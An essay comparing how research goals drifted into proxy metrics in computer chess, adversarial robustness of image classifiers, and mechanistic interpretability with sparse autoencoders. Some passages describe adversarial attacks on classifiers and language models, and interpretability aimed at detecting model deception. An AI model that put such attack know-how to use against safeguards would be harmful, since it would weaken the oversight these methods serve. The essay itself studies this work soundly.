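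Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), he conceded that the problem might have no practical importance, but hoped that a solution would "act as a wedge" for more significant problems. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including machines to design electrical filters, route telephone calls, translate languages and carry out logical deductions.

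Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a different aim for their own program, described in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958). They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The historian Ensmenger writes in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that they valued computer chess only as an attempt to simulate human thought, and insisted that a program should make good moves for the right reasons.

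In *Skill in Chess* (1988, first published in 1973), Simon and Chase gave a more modest reason for studying the game. Geneticists share a few standard organisms, such as the fruit fly *Drosophila*, so that their findings accumulate. Psychologists need standard tasks for the same purpose, and chess had proved to be a good one.

These goals are easy to confuse in hindsight. Shannon wanted programs to be selective about the moves they examined because this would make them faster and stronger, though Ensmenger describes him as favoring programs that imitate human players. Shannon's paper ends by denying that "we should design the strategy in our own image". Because computers are fast and accurate but poor at analysis, he thought they should rely on calculation more than people do. Anyone who faults Deep Blue for not thinking like a person is applying Newell and Simon's goal, which Shannon did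 not share.

### Why chess appealed

Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules and the object of the game are sharply defined. The problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. The game has discrete squares and moves, which suit a digital computer. Finally, most people believed that playing well requires thinking, so a good chess machine would force them either to admit that machines can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

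Ensmenger adds reasons that have more to do with chess players than with the game. They already had a notation for recording moves, a large library of analyzed games, and tournaments with established rules. From the 1960s they also had the rating system of the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

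A rating lead of 200 points therefore means scoring about 76% of the available game points. With this scale, programmers could show how much better their program was than last year's. People working on language or reasoning had no comparable scale. This difference mattered in the 1970s, when a critical report by the British mathematician James Lighthill led to cuts in funding for AI.

### How a program chooses a move

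Shannon's method begins with a formula for scoring a position. A bare version counts the pieces:

f = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′)

The letters stand for the numbers of White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the primed letters for Black's. A high score is good for White. Shannon's own version also has terms for checkmate, weak pawns and freedom of movement.

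The program lists White's possible moves and Black's replies to each, and scores the positions that result. It assumes Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1. This procedure is called minimax, because White takes the maximum of the minimums. To look further ahead, the program extends the tree of moves and works backwards from the final positions in the same way.

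The tree of possible moves is too large to search completely. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and three moves by each side give roughly a billion. Shannon calculated that a machine scoring a million positions a second would need more than 16 minutes to choose a move at that depth. Following every line to the end of a 40-move game would mean examining 10^120 variations.

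Alpha-beta pruning lets a program choose a move as good as a full search would find, while scoring fewer positions. Suppose the program has worked out that White's first move is worth +1. It turns to the second move and finds a Black reply that leads to −7. It can skip Black's other replies, because this one already makes the second move worse than the first. With 30 options at every turn, a full search of three moves by each side scores 729 million positions. Alpha-beta can score as few as about 54,000 if it always looks at the best moves first. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, Newell and Simon invented the technique, and several others did so independently, including John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". Newell and Simon wanted to simulate human thought, but the method they helped invent made it unnecessary for chess programs to do so.

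Even in alpha-beta's best case, searching one half-move deeper multiplies the work by about five and a half, so Ensmenger's claim that the performance of minimax programs rose linearly with computing power is too generous. But computers got faster so quickly that the programs improved anyway, and programmers didn't have to discover anything new about chess.

Strong human players consider far fewer positions than chess programs do. Shannon describes an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. One master considered 44 positions, whereas Deep Blue examined about 200 million every second. Much of the master's skill lay in knowing which positions to consider, and a program that examines nearly all of them can win without anyone learning how the master knew.

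### How winning took over

Shannon called exhaustive search "type A" and expected it to be slow and weak. He preferred "type B" programs, which follow only the promising lines. Most early programmers did too, and Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* reports that type B remained more popular until the 1970s. Then Chess 4.0, which combined minimax with alpha-beta pruning, won the Association for Computing Machinery's computer chess championship, and according to Ensmenger almost everyone abandoned type B.

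From then on, much of the work went into problems that exhaustive search had created. For example, if a program stops calculating just after White captures a queen, it evaluates the position as winning for White, although Black is about to recapture. Programmers call this the horizon effect and devoted great ingenuity to it. The problem would interest only people building such programs, so the turn to problems like it is a good candidate for what Lakatos called a degenerating problem-shift. Ensmenger also cites evidence from Jonathan Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy that programs sometimes played better when they had less chess knowledge built in.

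AI researchers also used chess results to answer critics. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus mocked a program that had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers then arranged for Dreyfus, who had never claimed to be good at chess, to play the program MacHack, which beat him. A bulletin for AI researchers celebrated the result in a headline, though Dreyfus's weakness at chess had no bearing on his case against symbolic AI. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, which gave programmers another reason to focus on winning.

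Nobody seems to have announced that the goal had changed. Simon went on studying human players, while the tournaments attracted engineers who had never promised to explain thought. On its website for the 1997 match, IBM even answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. The original goal lapsed mostly because different people took over computer chess, and it would be unfair to accuse them of abandoning it. Newell, Shaw and Simon were partly responsible too, because they had treated a successful chess machine as a sign that its makers had reached the core of human intellect. This invited people to look at the results and forget the reasons for building such a machine. In 1957 Simon had also forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, which made winning a milestone in its own right.

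Ensmenger argues more broadly that the success of minimax narrowed AI as a whole. He compares chess with the real *Drosophila*, which helped some branches of genetics flourish while others, such as embryology, received too little attention. He shows convincingly that this happened within computer chess. His case is weaker for the rest of the field, which in the same decades also produced expert systems and much work on language and vision. Nobody knows whether further work on type B programs would have led to a theory of thinking.

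### Very fast fruit flies

The comparison of chess to fruit flies goes back to Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician whose institute played a match against Stanford by telegraph in the 1960s. McCarthy (1990), in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, recalled that Kronrod may have made the comparison when physicists complained about the computer time he was using.

McCarthy liked the comparison but thought that computer chess had failed to live up to it. In a 1989 talk to computer-chess people, published as *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, he told them that they were either sportsmen or businessmen, and that neither group cared much about publishing how their programs worked. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) called Deep Blue's victory the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and "a major sporting event". Goodhart's law had affected the whole field, which McCarthy illustrated by imagining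 geneticists who had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have produced some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

The 1989 talk contains a better argument than the joke, based on an endgame from Hans Berliner's 1974 doctoral thesis. Berliner had used the position to show that programs needed an overall strategy, because a program looking five half-moves ahead would miss the right idea. McCarthy asked some entrants in the 1989 world computer championship to try it on their programs, and every program solved it by brute force within twenty seconds.

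McCarthy then explained how a person would do it. White's king should walk around the pawns and capture one of Black's from the side. Black's king can't interfere, because it has to stay within a group of eight squares to stop another white pawn from becoming a queen. The player can ignore its exact moves within those squares. If White's king started further away, the plan might take 14 moves instead of 10, but a person would find it no harder. The programs had passed Berliner's test without the strategy he had designed it to require. In 1974 a correct answer would have been good evidence of planning, but by 1989 a fast enough computer could find it without planning.

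McCarthy thought chess could still be useful for studying thought. In his 1997 review, in a passage reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, he praised Barbara Liskov's early work on endgames. Liskov found that chess books teach readers to tell whether one position is an improvement on another, rather than giving them a procedure for winning. McCarthy believed that AI would need to make this kind of comparison. Liskov's program would not have won tournaments, because it handled only a few simple endgames.

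### A defence of computer chess

Chess programmers developed some techniques that were useful elsewhere. One was iterative deepening, in which a program searches one step ahead, then two, then three, until its time runs out. In 1985 Richard Korf adapted it for puzzles and other problems with no opponent. Psychologists also learned a lot from chess. De Groot, and later Chase and Simon, found that strong players can reconstruct a position after seeing it for a few seconds. Chase and Simon showed that this ability largely disappears if the pieces are placed at random, which suggests that experts recognize familiar patterns. This finding counts as a success for the goal that Simon and Chase stated in 1973, but it came from experiments on people and did not depend on computers winning tournaments.

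Programs that learn provide a stronger defence. Shannon had considered a program that would adjust its own scoring formula based on the results of its games, but thought the available methods impractical. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which received only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, which is much closer to Shannon's type B. AlphaZero also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. Kasparov argued after AlphaZero's success that chess was still a "laboratory of cognition". Shannon's list had also included "machines capable of logical deduction", and in 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof used an approach based on AlphaZero's to solve three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

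This supports Shannon's hunch that games would be a way into more important problems. But the tournament programmers of the 1970s, whose tradition led to Deep Blue, shouldn't be credited with AlphaZero. It grew out of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for Go, a game with too many possible moves for brute force to work. McCarthy had recommended Go as a test in 1989 largely for this reason, and Ensmenger reported in 2011 that other researchers had similar hopes for it.

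### The AI effect

AI researchers have their own complaint about changing goals, which is that as soon as a machine can do something, critics decide that it never took intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this "AI effect" by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Shannon's remark about restricting the concept of thinking anticipated the complaint by decades, and his word "further" suggests that he had already seen people restrict it.

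The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter publicly changed his mind about what chess requires. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. Ensmenger quotes Hofstadter's reaction from a newspaper article that month, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." Hofstadter said he now realized that it didn't, and compared the machine to an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings.

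Hofstadter restricted the concept of thinking, as Shannon had said people might, but he did it openly and admitted that he had been wrong. He had also learned from Deep Blue that the whole project rested on a false assumption, that nobody could play excellent chess without thinking as people do. A critic who shared that assumption in 1960 but announced in 1997 that chess had obviously been mere calculation all along would be changing the original question after the fact.

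Other critics had no need to change their minds. If Newell and Simon wanted good moves for the right reasons in 1958, then someone who objected in 1997 that Deep Blue's moves came from brute force was applying a standard the field had already published. Readers can tell the two groups of critics apart by checking what they said before the match.

### Scoring the case

Computer chess fully achieved its proxy goal of winning games. A machine became the best player in the world thirty years later than Simon had forecast, and machines have stayed ahead since. This was a considerable feat of engineering that took many able people four decades.

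Newell and Simon's goal of explaining human thought went largely unmet, at least by the programs that won. Their successors can't call this a success by saying that the aim was always to beat the champion. The verdict on Shannon's goal is more mixed and depends on the date. In 1997, little on his list of eight machines owed much to chess search. Today, work on mathematical proof can plausibly be traced back to games, mainly through Go and learning methods that Shannon had thought impractical.

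## Adversarial robustness: from secure systems to small image perturbations

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a machine-learning model err. Since 2013 researchers have tried to build image classifiers that resist such inputs. Alignment researchers share the concern, because an AI system that behaves well on ordinary inputs may misbehave on inputs chosen to make it do so. Some have worked on this problem directly, as in the reliability project at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization. Work on image classifiers has had a precise measure of success, which most alignment research lacks, but researchers have disagreed for years about how that measure relates to their stated reasons for the work.

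### Two motives

The work began as a puzzle about how neural networks classify things. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a different label. People could hardly see the changes, yet in one set of examples the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Random noise did much less damage. A network still recognised about half of the handwritten digits that noise had made almost unreadable to people, but none of the deliberately altered digits, which people could read easily. Many altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. The researchers concluded that networks have "intrinsic blind spots".

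In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a false front that looks convincing only from the expected direction. They wrote that a model can label test data correctly without truly understanding its task. Neither paper argued that the discovery was a security threat.

Later work emphasized security. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that companies were putting classifiers into cars, face recognition and malware detection. They also repeated the older worry that networks do not learn the underlying concepts robustly. They were optimistic about both, and wrote that their findings "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach".

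The two original goals were to build a classifier that makes the distinctions people make and a system that stays safe when somebody attacks it. Researchers came to use the same number to measure both.

### Accuracy within a pixel budget

A digital image is a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Call the picture x and the list of changes to it δ. Researchers measure the size of the changes with an Lp norm:

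‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance, which Szegedy's group used. As p grows, the largest change matters more, and in the limit, written L∞, only the largest change counts.

Now let f be a classifier, y the correct label and ε the budget for changes. The usual measure is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right whatever anyone does within the budget:

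robust accuracy = P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The standard budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each of an image's 3,072 color values by up to 8. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all of them by 8 but none by 9. Sliding the whole image sideways by one pixel also exceeds the budget, though a person would barely notice it. Where a dark edge with value 40 meets a bright background with value 200, the slide changes a value by 160, which is twenty times the budget.

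Goodfellow's group explained why such small changes can matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, by a weight with an average size of 0.01, then adds up the results. Changing one value by 8/255 shifts the total by about 0.0003. Changing every value by that much, with each change shifting the total in the same direction, shifts it by about 0.96, which may well be enough to change the answer. The group argued that real networks behave enough like this sum to be vulnerable in the same way.

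They used L∞ because image files often store each value to the nearest 1/255, so a classifier shouldn't react to anything smaller. That justifies only a budget below 1/255, which is much tighter than 8/255. Their own experiments used budgets well above 1/255, which they justified separately for handwritten digits by noting that people can still read the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wanted the bound to capture whether two pictures look alike, and said that "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity" were an important direction for future research.

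They then trained networks on the measure directly, by solving

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ is the network's adjustable parameters and L is its loss. The inner part finds the permitted change that does the most harm, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce that harm. If the result were close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network kept 89.3% accuracy under the hardest test they ran. On CIFAR-10 it kept 45.8%, which they called "still far from satisfactory".

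### Looking for the attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined whether the research fitted its stated security motive. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which an attacker receives a random picture from the dataset and may only make changes with a small norm. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example.

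The most common example in the literature was an attacker who makes tiny alterations to a stop sign so that self-driving cars miss it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. Wind also knocks signs over, so the cars' designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match does need to get past an automatic copyright check, but viewers will tolerate obvious changes such as cropping. Spammers make their images from scratch, so the images don't have to resemble an original. Real attackers have constraints, but rarely a limit on how much they can change each pixel.

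An attacker may not need to alter an image, because every classifier gets some unaltered images wrong and the attacker can keep submitting images until one works. Many defences made this easier by increasing the number of these mistakes. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues defended misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for the same design with normal training.

Gilmer's group also tested the best MNIST defence on digits with visibly altered backgrounds. People could still read the digits, but the defended network's accuracy fell to zero. Its designers had not claimed it would withstand such changes, so it is hard to call this a failure on their part. But it is good evidence that a high score on the proxy was a poor guide to performance against attackers who ignore the perturbation budget.

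The search for a realistic case was informal, and the paper acknowledges that one might still be found. Four years later, *Ares* (2022), which introduced a tool for simulating attackers and defenders, still described the usual threat model as "unmotivating" to people who build machine-learning systems.

Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on the 2013 and 2014 papers, also co-authored this critique but disagreed with part of it. In a subsection under his own name, he argued that researchers should weigh ordinary mistakes against resistance to attack according to the conditions in which people will use the model. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model was worth its extra mistakes only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Such a trade can be sensible, but making it requires some knowledge of the attackers.

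### The case for a toy problem

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper used the Lp problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so this is a founder's recollection, written four years later, and it deserves some caution. The plan was reasonable. An attacker who may change a picture in any way may also make tiny changes, so a classifier that tiny changes can fool will not withstand the stronger attacker either. Clear rules also let research groups compare their results, and if they can't solve the easy version, they have little reason to expect success on a harder one.

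The first of these arguments holds only for attackers who can set pixel values directly, for instance by uploading a file. Someone who defaces a road sign can't set each pixel in a car's camera image, so a classifier that does badly on the toy problem might still be hard for that person to fool. The hope that solutions would carry over also had little support by 2018. Gilmer's group reported that the best methods essentially trained on the metric itself and seemed not to protect against other kinds of change.

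The toy problem is much easier to justify under the older goal, because it can be interesting without a plausible attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists the gap between people and machines as one reason to study defences, since small changes can reduce even a classifier that outperforms people to random guessing. If a change that people can't see reverses the classifier's answer, the classifier depends on something that people don't. Gilmer's group accepted this kind of justification, and advised researchers either to model a real attacker or to give some other reason for studying small changes.

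### The scores

Even the proxy was hard to measure. Nobody can check every permitted change to a picture, so researchers try the strongest attacks they have and count how many pictures the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. By 2018, later work had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their designers had reported, according to Gilmer and colleagues. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Francesco Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020, dealt with much of this problem by ranking models under a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack.

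The leaderboard's main track uses CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget. A critique of the benchmark, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), put the leading scores at around 60%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the best score from 71% to 74%. Bunzel's audit, *VanillaBench* (2026), found that the top model in July 2026 dated from 2024 and scored 75.28%, and that nothing on the leaderboard was newer than 2024. Mądry's group used different attacks in 2017, so their 45.8% is only roughly comparable, but the improvement since then is clearly large.

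Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data and extrapolated to estimate how high the scores could go. The extrapolated scores leveled off near 90%. In a small study, they showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated from this that people would also score around 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer looked like the labeled object. Matching people with existing methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

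If that estimate is right, the best model is about 15 points short of human performance, not 25, and no one can reach a perfect score. It also means that the budget is a poor stand-in for "looks the same", because it includes some changes that alter what the picture shows and excludes the one-pixel slide, which leaves the content unchanged.

Progress on the proxy reduced accuracy on unaltered images, a loss that the robustness literature seldom showed. The top RobustBench model classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Part of that difference comes from comparing different designs. For 96 of the 98 models in this track, there is an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and the robust models score 7.6 points lower on average. Bunzel attributes the lack of comparisons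 with ordinary models partly to the papers' audience, since robustness researchers usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust ones. Eight years earlier, Gilmer's group had asked for a justification of this loss of accuracy.

### What researchers declared

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged in *Position* that the toy problem was still "largely unsolved" after a decade, and that the field had meanwhile moved on to language models. They first subtitled the paper "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate", then changed this to "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress" for a 2026 conference. They complain that the new problems have no agreed limit on what an attacker may do and no formal definition of a harmful answer. Defences for language models have often failed against determined attackers. Nicholas Carlini, one of the four researchers,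 had helped to show that many of the earlier image defences failed, and people who do that work may be inclined to pessimism.

They also present the opposing view, that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security. This is more or less what Gilmer's group had asked for. Rando and colleagues value work on real vulnerabilities too, but think that scientific progress needs small, well-defined problems on which researchers can tell whether they are making progress. They grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but doubt that the worst case has improved much. Like Gilmer's group before them, they want every paper to state whether it is about real security or scientific understanding, which suggests that many papers still don't.

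Researchers declared some changes of goal but not others. Mądry's group openly narrowed the problem and said that better measures of similarity should follow. But the main leaderboard still used the group's dataset and perturbation budget in 2026, and nobody seems to have announced that the provisional measure had become permanent. Many papers also kept citing security as the reason for work that measured something else, in effect replacing the goal with a proxy without saying so.

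Researchers in this field have otherwise been unusually honest. One of the founders put his name to the objection, whereas in computer chess the original aim lapsed as other people took over. Mądry's group published their code and invited others to break their networks, and researchers who broke defences published the results.

The simplified problem was relevant to the goal of building classifiers whose labels match what people see. It exposed a real gap, and later work closed a good part of it, at least for small images and one kind of change. The problem was much less relevant to security. A low score was a fair warning wherever attackers could control the pixels, but a high score never showed that a system was secure. Even when changes stay within the allowed size, the best model on the leaderboard fails on about one image in four, so an attacker who can choose the image can pick one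 on which the model fails.

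## Mechanistic interpretability: from full reverse engineering to useful tasks

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead work on narrower safety problems and judge its progress by success on specific tasks. Unlike robustness researchers, who had let a provisional measure become permanent without announcing it, the DeepMind team published its reasons for the change and an account of its mistakes, so outsiders can compare the new goal with what the field's founders wrote.

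### Two original goals

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result called its activation. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers, but nobody knows what most of them mean.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying neural networks the way biologists study cells. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in activation space that represent something people can understand, such as a curve or a dog's head. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

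Much of their evidence came from neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves at particular angles. They offered seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. In one, they worked out how the network detected curves, set the weights of new neurons by hand to do the same, and found that the new neurons behaved much like the originals. They wanted claims about circuits to be falsifiable, which meant that anyone who understood a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

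More broadly, they hoped that "with sufficient effort" researchers could break down statements about a whole model's behaviour into statements about circuits. The essay gives no date for this and doesn't specify how much of a network the explanation should cover. It presents the work as natural science and makes no promise about safety.

By 2022, Olah and others at the AI company Anthropic had published their safety goal, which was to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought it would help to list every feature in the model, a plan that researchers call enumerative safety. They expected any model that knows about the world to have features for deception, but hoped to show that these features play no part in certain circuits. They also wrote that explanations would have to hold for all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

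In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described this as a "north star" and gave "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim he wanted to be able to make. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working, so it overstates the goal to say that Anthropic promised to prove its models honest. Olah also wrote that nearly all the ideas in his note had appeared in earlier papers. That is true of the safety goal if he meant papers from 2022, but in 2020 the founders had published only the scientific goal.

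Other people made the goal sound more certain than Olah had. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he sometimes met people who thought interpreting a network was the only way to trust it, and would let them be confident it wasn't deceptive. Nanda thought no field of safety research should be expected to provide that confidence.

### What "mechanistic" came to mean

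The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has changed over time. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, in *Mechanistic?* (2024), distinguish four uses of the term. The narrowest technical use covers only research that makes claims about cause and effect inside a model, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The term can also refer to a particular community of researchers, many of them interested in AI safety, or to interpretability research in general.

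*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, uses the term in close to its narrow sense, to describe a bottom-up approach that seeks the precise computations turning inputs into outputs. It treats manipulating high-level concepts such as honesty inside a model as a different approach, called representation engineering. A year later, Nanda summed up mechanistic interpretability to Wiblin as using a model's internals to understand it.

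A result can count as a success for mechanistic interpretability in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. A fair assessment of the original goals has to use the narrow sense, because Olah's group set out to explain circuits.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The founders knew from the start about the main obstacle, which is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The 2020 essay describes one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons.

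Anthropic's researchers first hoped to train models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that they gave this up and explains why with a small example. Suppose one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, is present at a time, and each determines a different next word. The model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings even without superposition.

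They turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers train on the activations of a finished model. An SAE takes a list of activations x and computes a strength for each of its own features:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

Here Wₑ, b and c are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

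x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers choose λ to set how much the penalty counts.

For example, take a layer with two neurons, whose activations are (3, 4), and an SAE with three features pointing in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let b be zero and λ be 0.1. The SAE could rebuild the activations exactly by using the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a penalty of 0.7, or by using the third feature alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 0.5. Training therefore favours the single feature. Lowering its strength to 4.95 is slightly better still, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises, so an SAE of this kind makes errors by design.

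Bricken's group tried the method on a tiny language model with 512 neurons in the relevant layer. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of that layer's activity and mainly studied one SAE with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to this feature, but an SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting point, had a very similar one.

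This was progress toward the 2020 goal, because the group had found a way around the obstacle the founders had named. In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, and reported finding millions of features, some related to deception. The company said that finding a full set by the same method would take far more computing power than training the model had taken.

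### A score that nobody could interpret

Machine-learning researchers can usually tell whether a method is working from a single number. Bricken and colleagues looked for such a number for SAEs but had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They relied instead on several signs, including reconstruction error and whether people could make sense of the features.

Over the next year many researchers competed to lower the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 announcement, says the team did this for much of 2024 and regrets it. The team had taken up SAEs hoping to make any activation interpretable. After six months its scores had improved, but it felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could do that. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant if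 it wasn't zero, or how small it had to be.

An SAE can easily achieve low error without providing any understanding of the model. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that an SAE has more features than its input has numbers, so without pressure towards sparsity it could learn to pass its input through almost unchanged. It also notes that even zero error does not guarantee a unique explanation. In the example with two neurons, the SAE would have learned the third feature even if the model had really been using the first two, and this wrong explanation would have scored better than the correct one.

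Researchers also tried to measure the error by its effect on the model. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. This comparison makes the size of the loss easier to grasp, but doesn't show which abilities the model lost.

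Enumerative safety requires that information, and an average error is nearly useless for it. Suppose a feature that matters for deception is active on one token in a million. If an SAE missed it and reconstructed nothing on those tokens, the average error would rise by only about one part in a million. Olah made the general point in 2023 that machine learning usually deals with averages, whereas safety depends on the worst case. Lowering the average error brought researchers closer to a compact description of typical activity, but gave them almost no evidence about whether they had found every dangerous feature.

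### Tests against simpler methods

Researchers learned more when they tested SAEs on useful tasks. They usually compared SAEs with a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to make a yes-or-no prediction. Training a probe requires labelled examples but no theory of how the network works.

In March 2025 the DeepMind team published negative results from a test on detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on one set of prompts and tested them on others that looked different, including attempts to trick the model. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable SAE features would handle unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary probe, because it would depend on the right concept. But a probe that used a single SAE feature didn't fit the training examples well. A probe that used about 20 did well on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar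 ones it was clearly worse than the ordinary probe, which was almost perfect. Training new SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), ran a much broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. They concentrated on conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as very few training examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but that could happen by luck. So they tested whether adding SAE probes to the standard methods would help a researcher who chose among methods using training data alone, and found no consistent gain. The paper isn't fully independent of DeepMind's result, because Nanda and another member of the team worked on both.

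Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford tested steering as well as detection in *AxBench* (2025), using 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes. For detection, SAEs scored about 0.70 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it gave a detector that scored about 0.94. For steering, SAEs scored about 0.17 out of 2, and asking the model to include the concept scored about 0.89.

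The AxBench scores partly reflect how the researchers picked SAE features. They relied on automatically written labels, and the detection score rose to about 0.91 when they used labelled examples instead. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues showed that choosing features by their effect on the model's output made SAE steering two to three times better. Google DeepMind also mentions a study in which SAEs were better at detecting personal information, but not when all the text was in English.

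Even with these corrections, the tests are strong evidence against one reason for building SAEs, the prediction that interpretable probes would cope better with unfamiliar data. Lakatos valued predictions that rivals would not make, and this was one, but it mostly failed. DeepMind's researchers published the failure themselves and cut back their work on SAEs.

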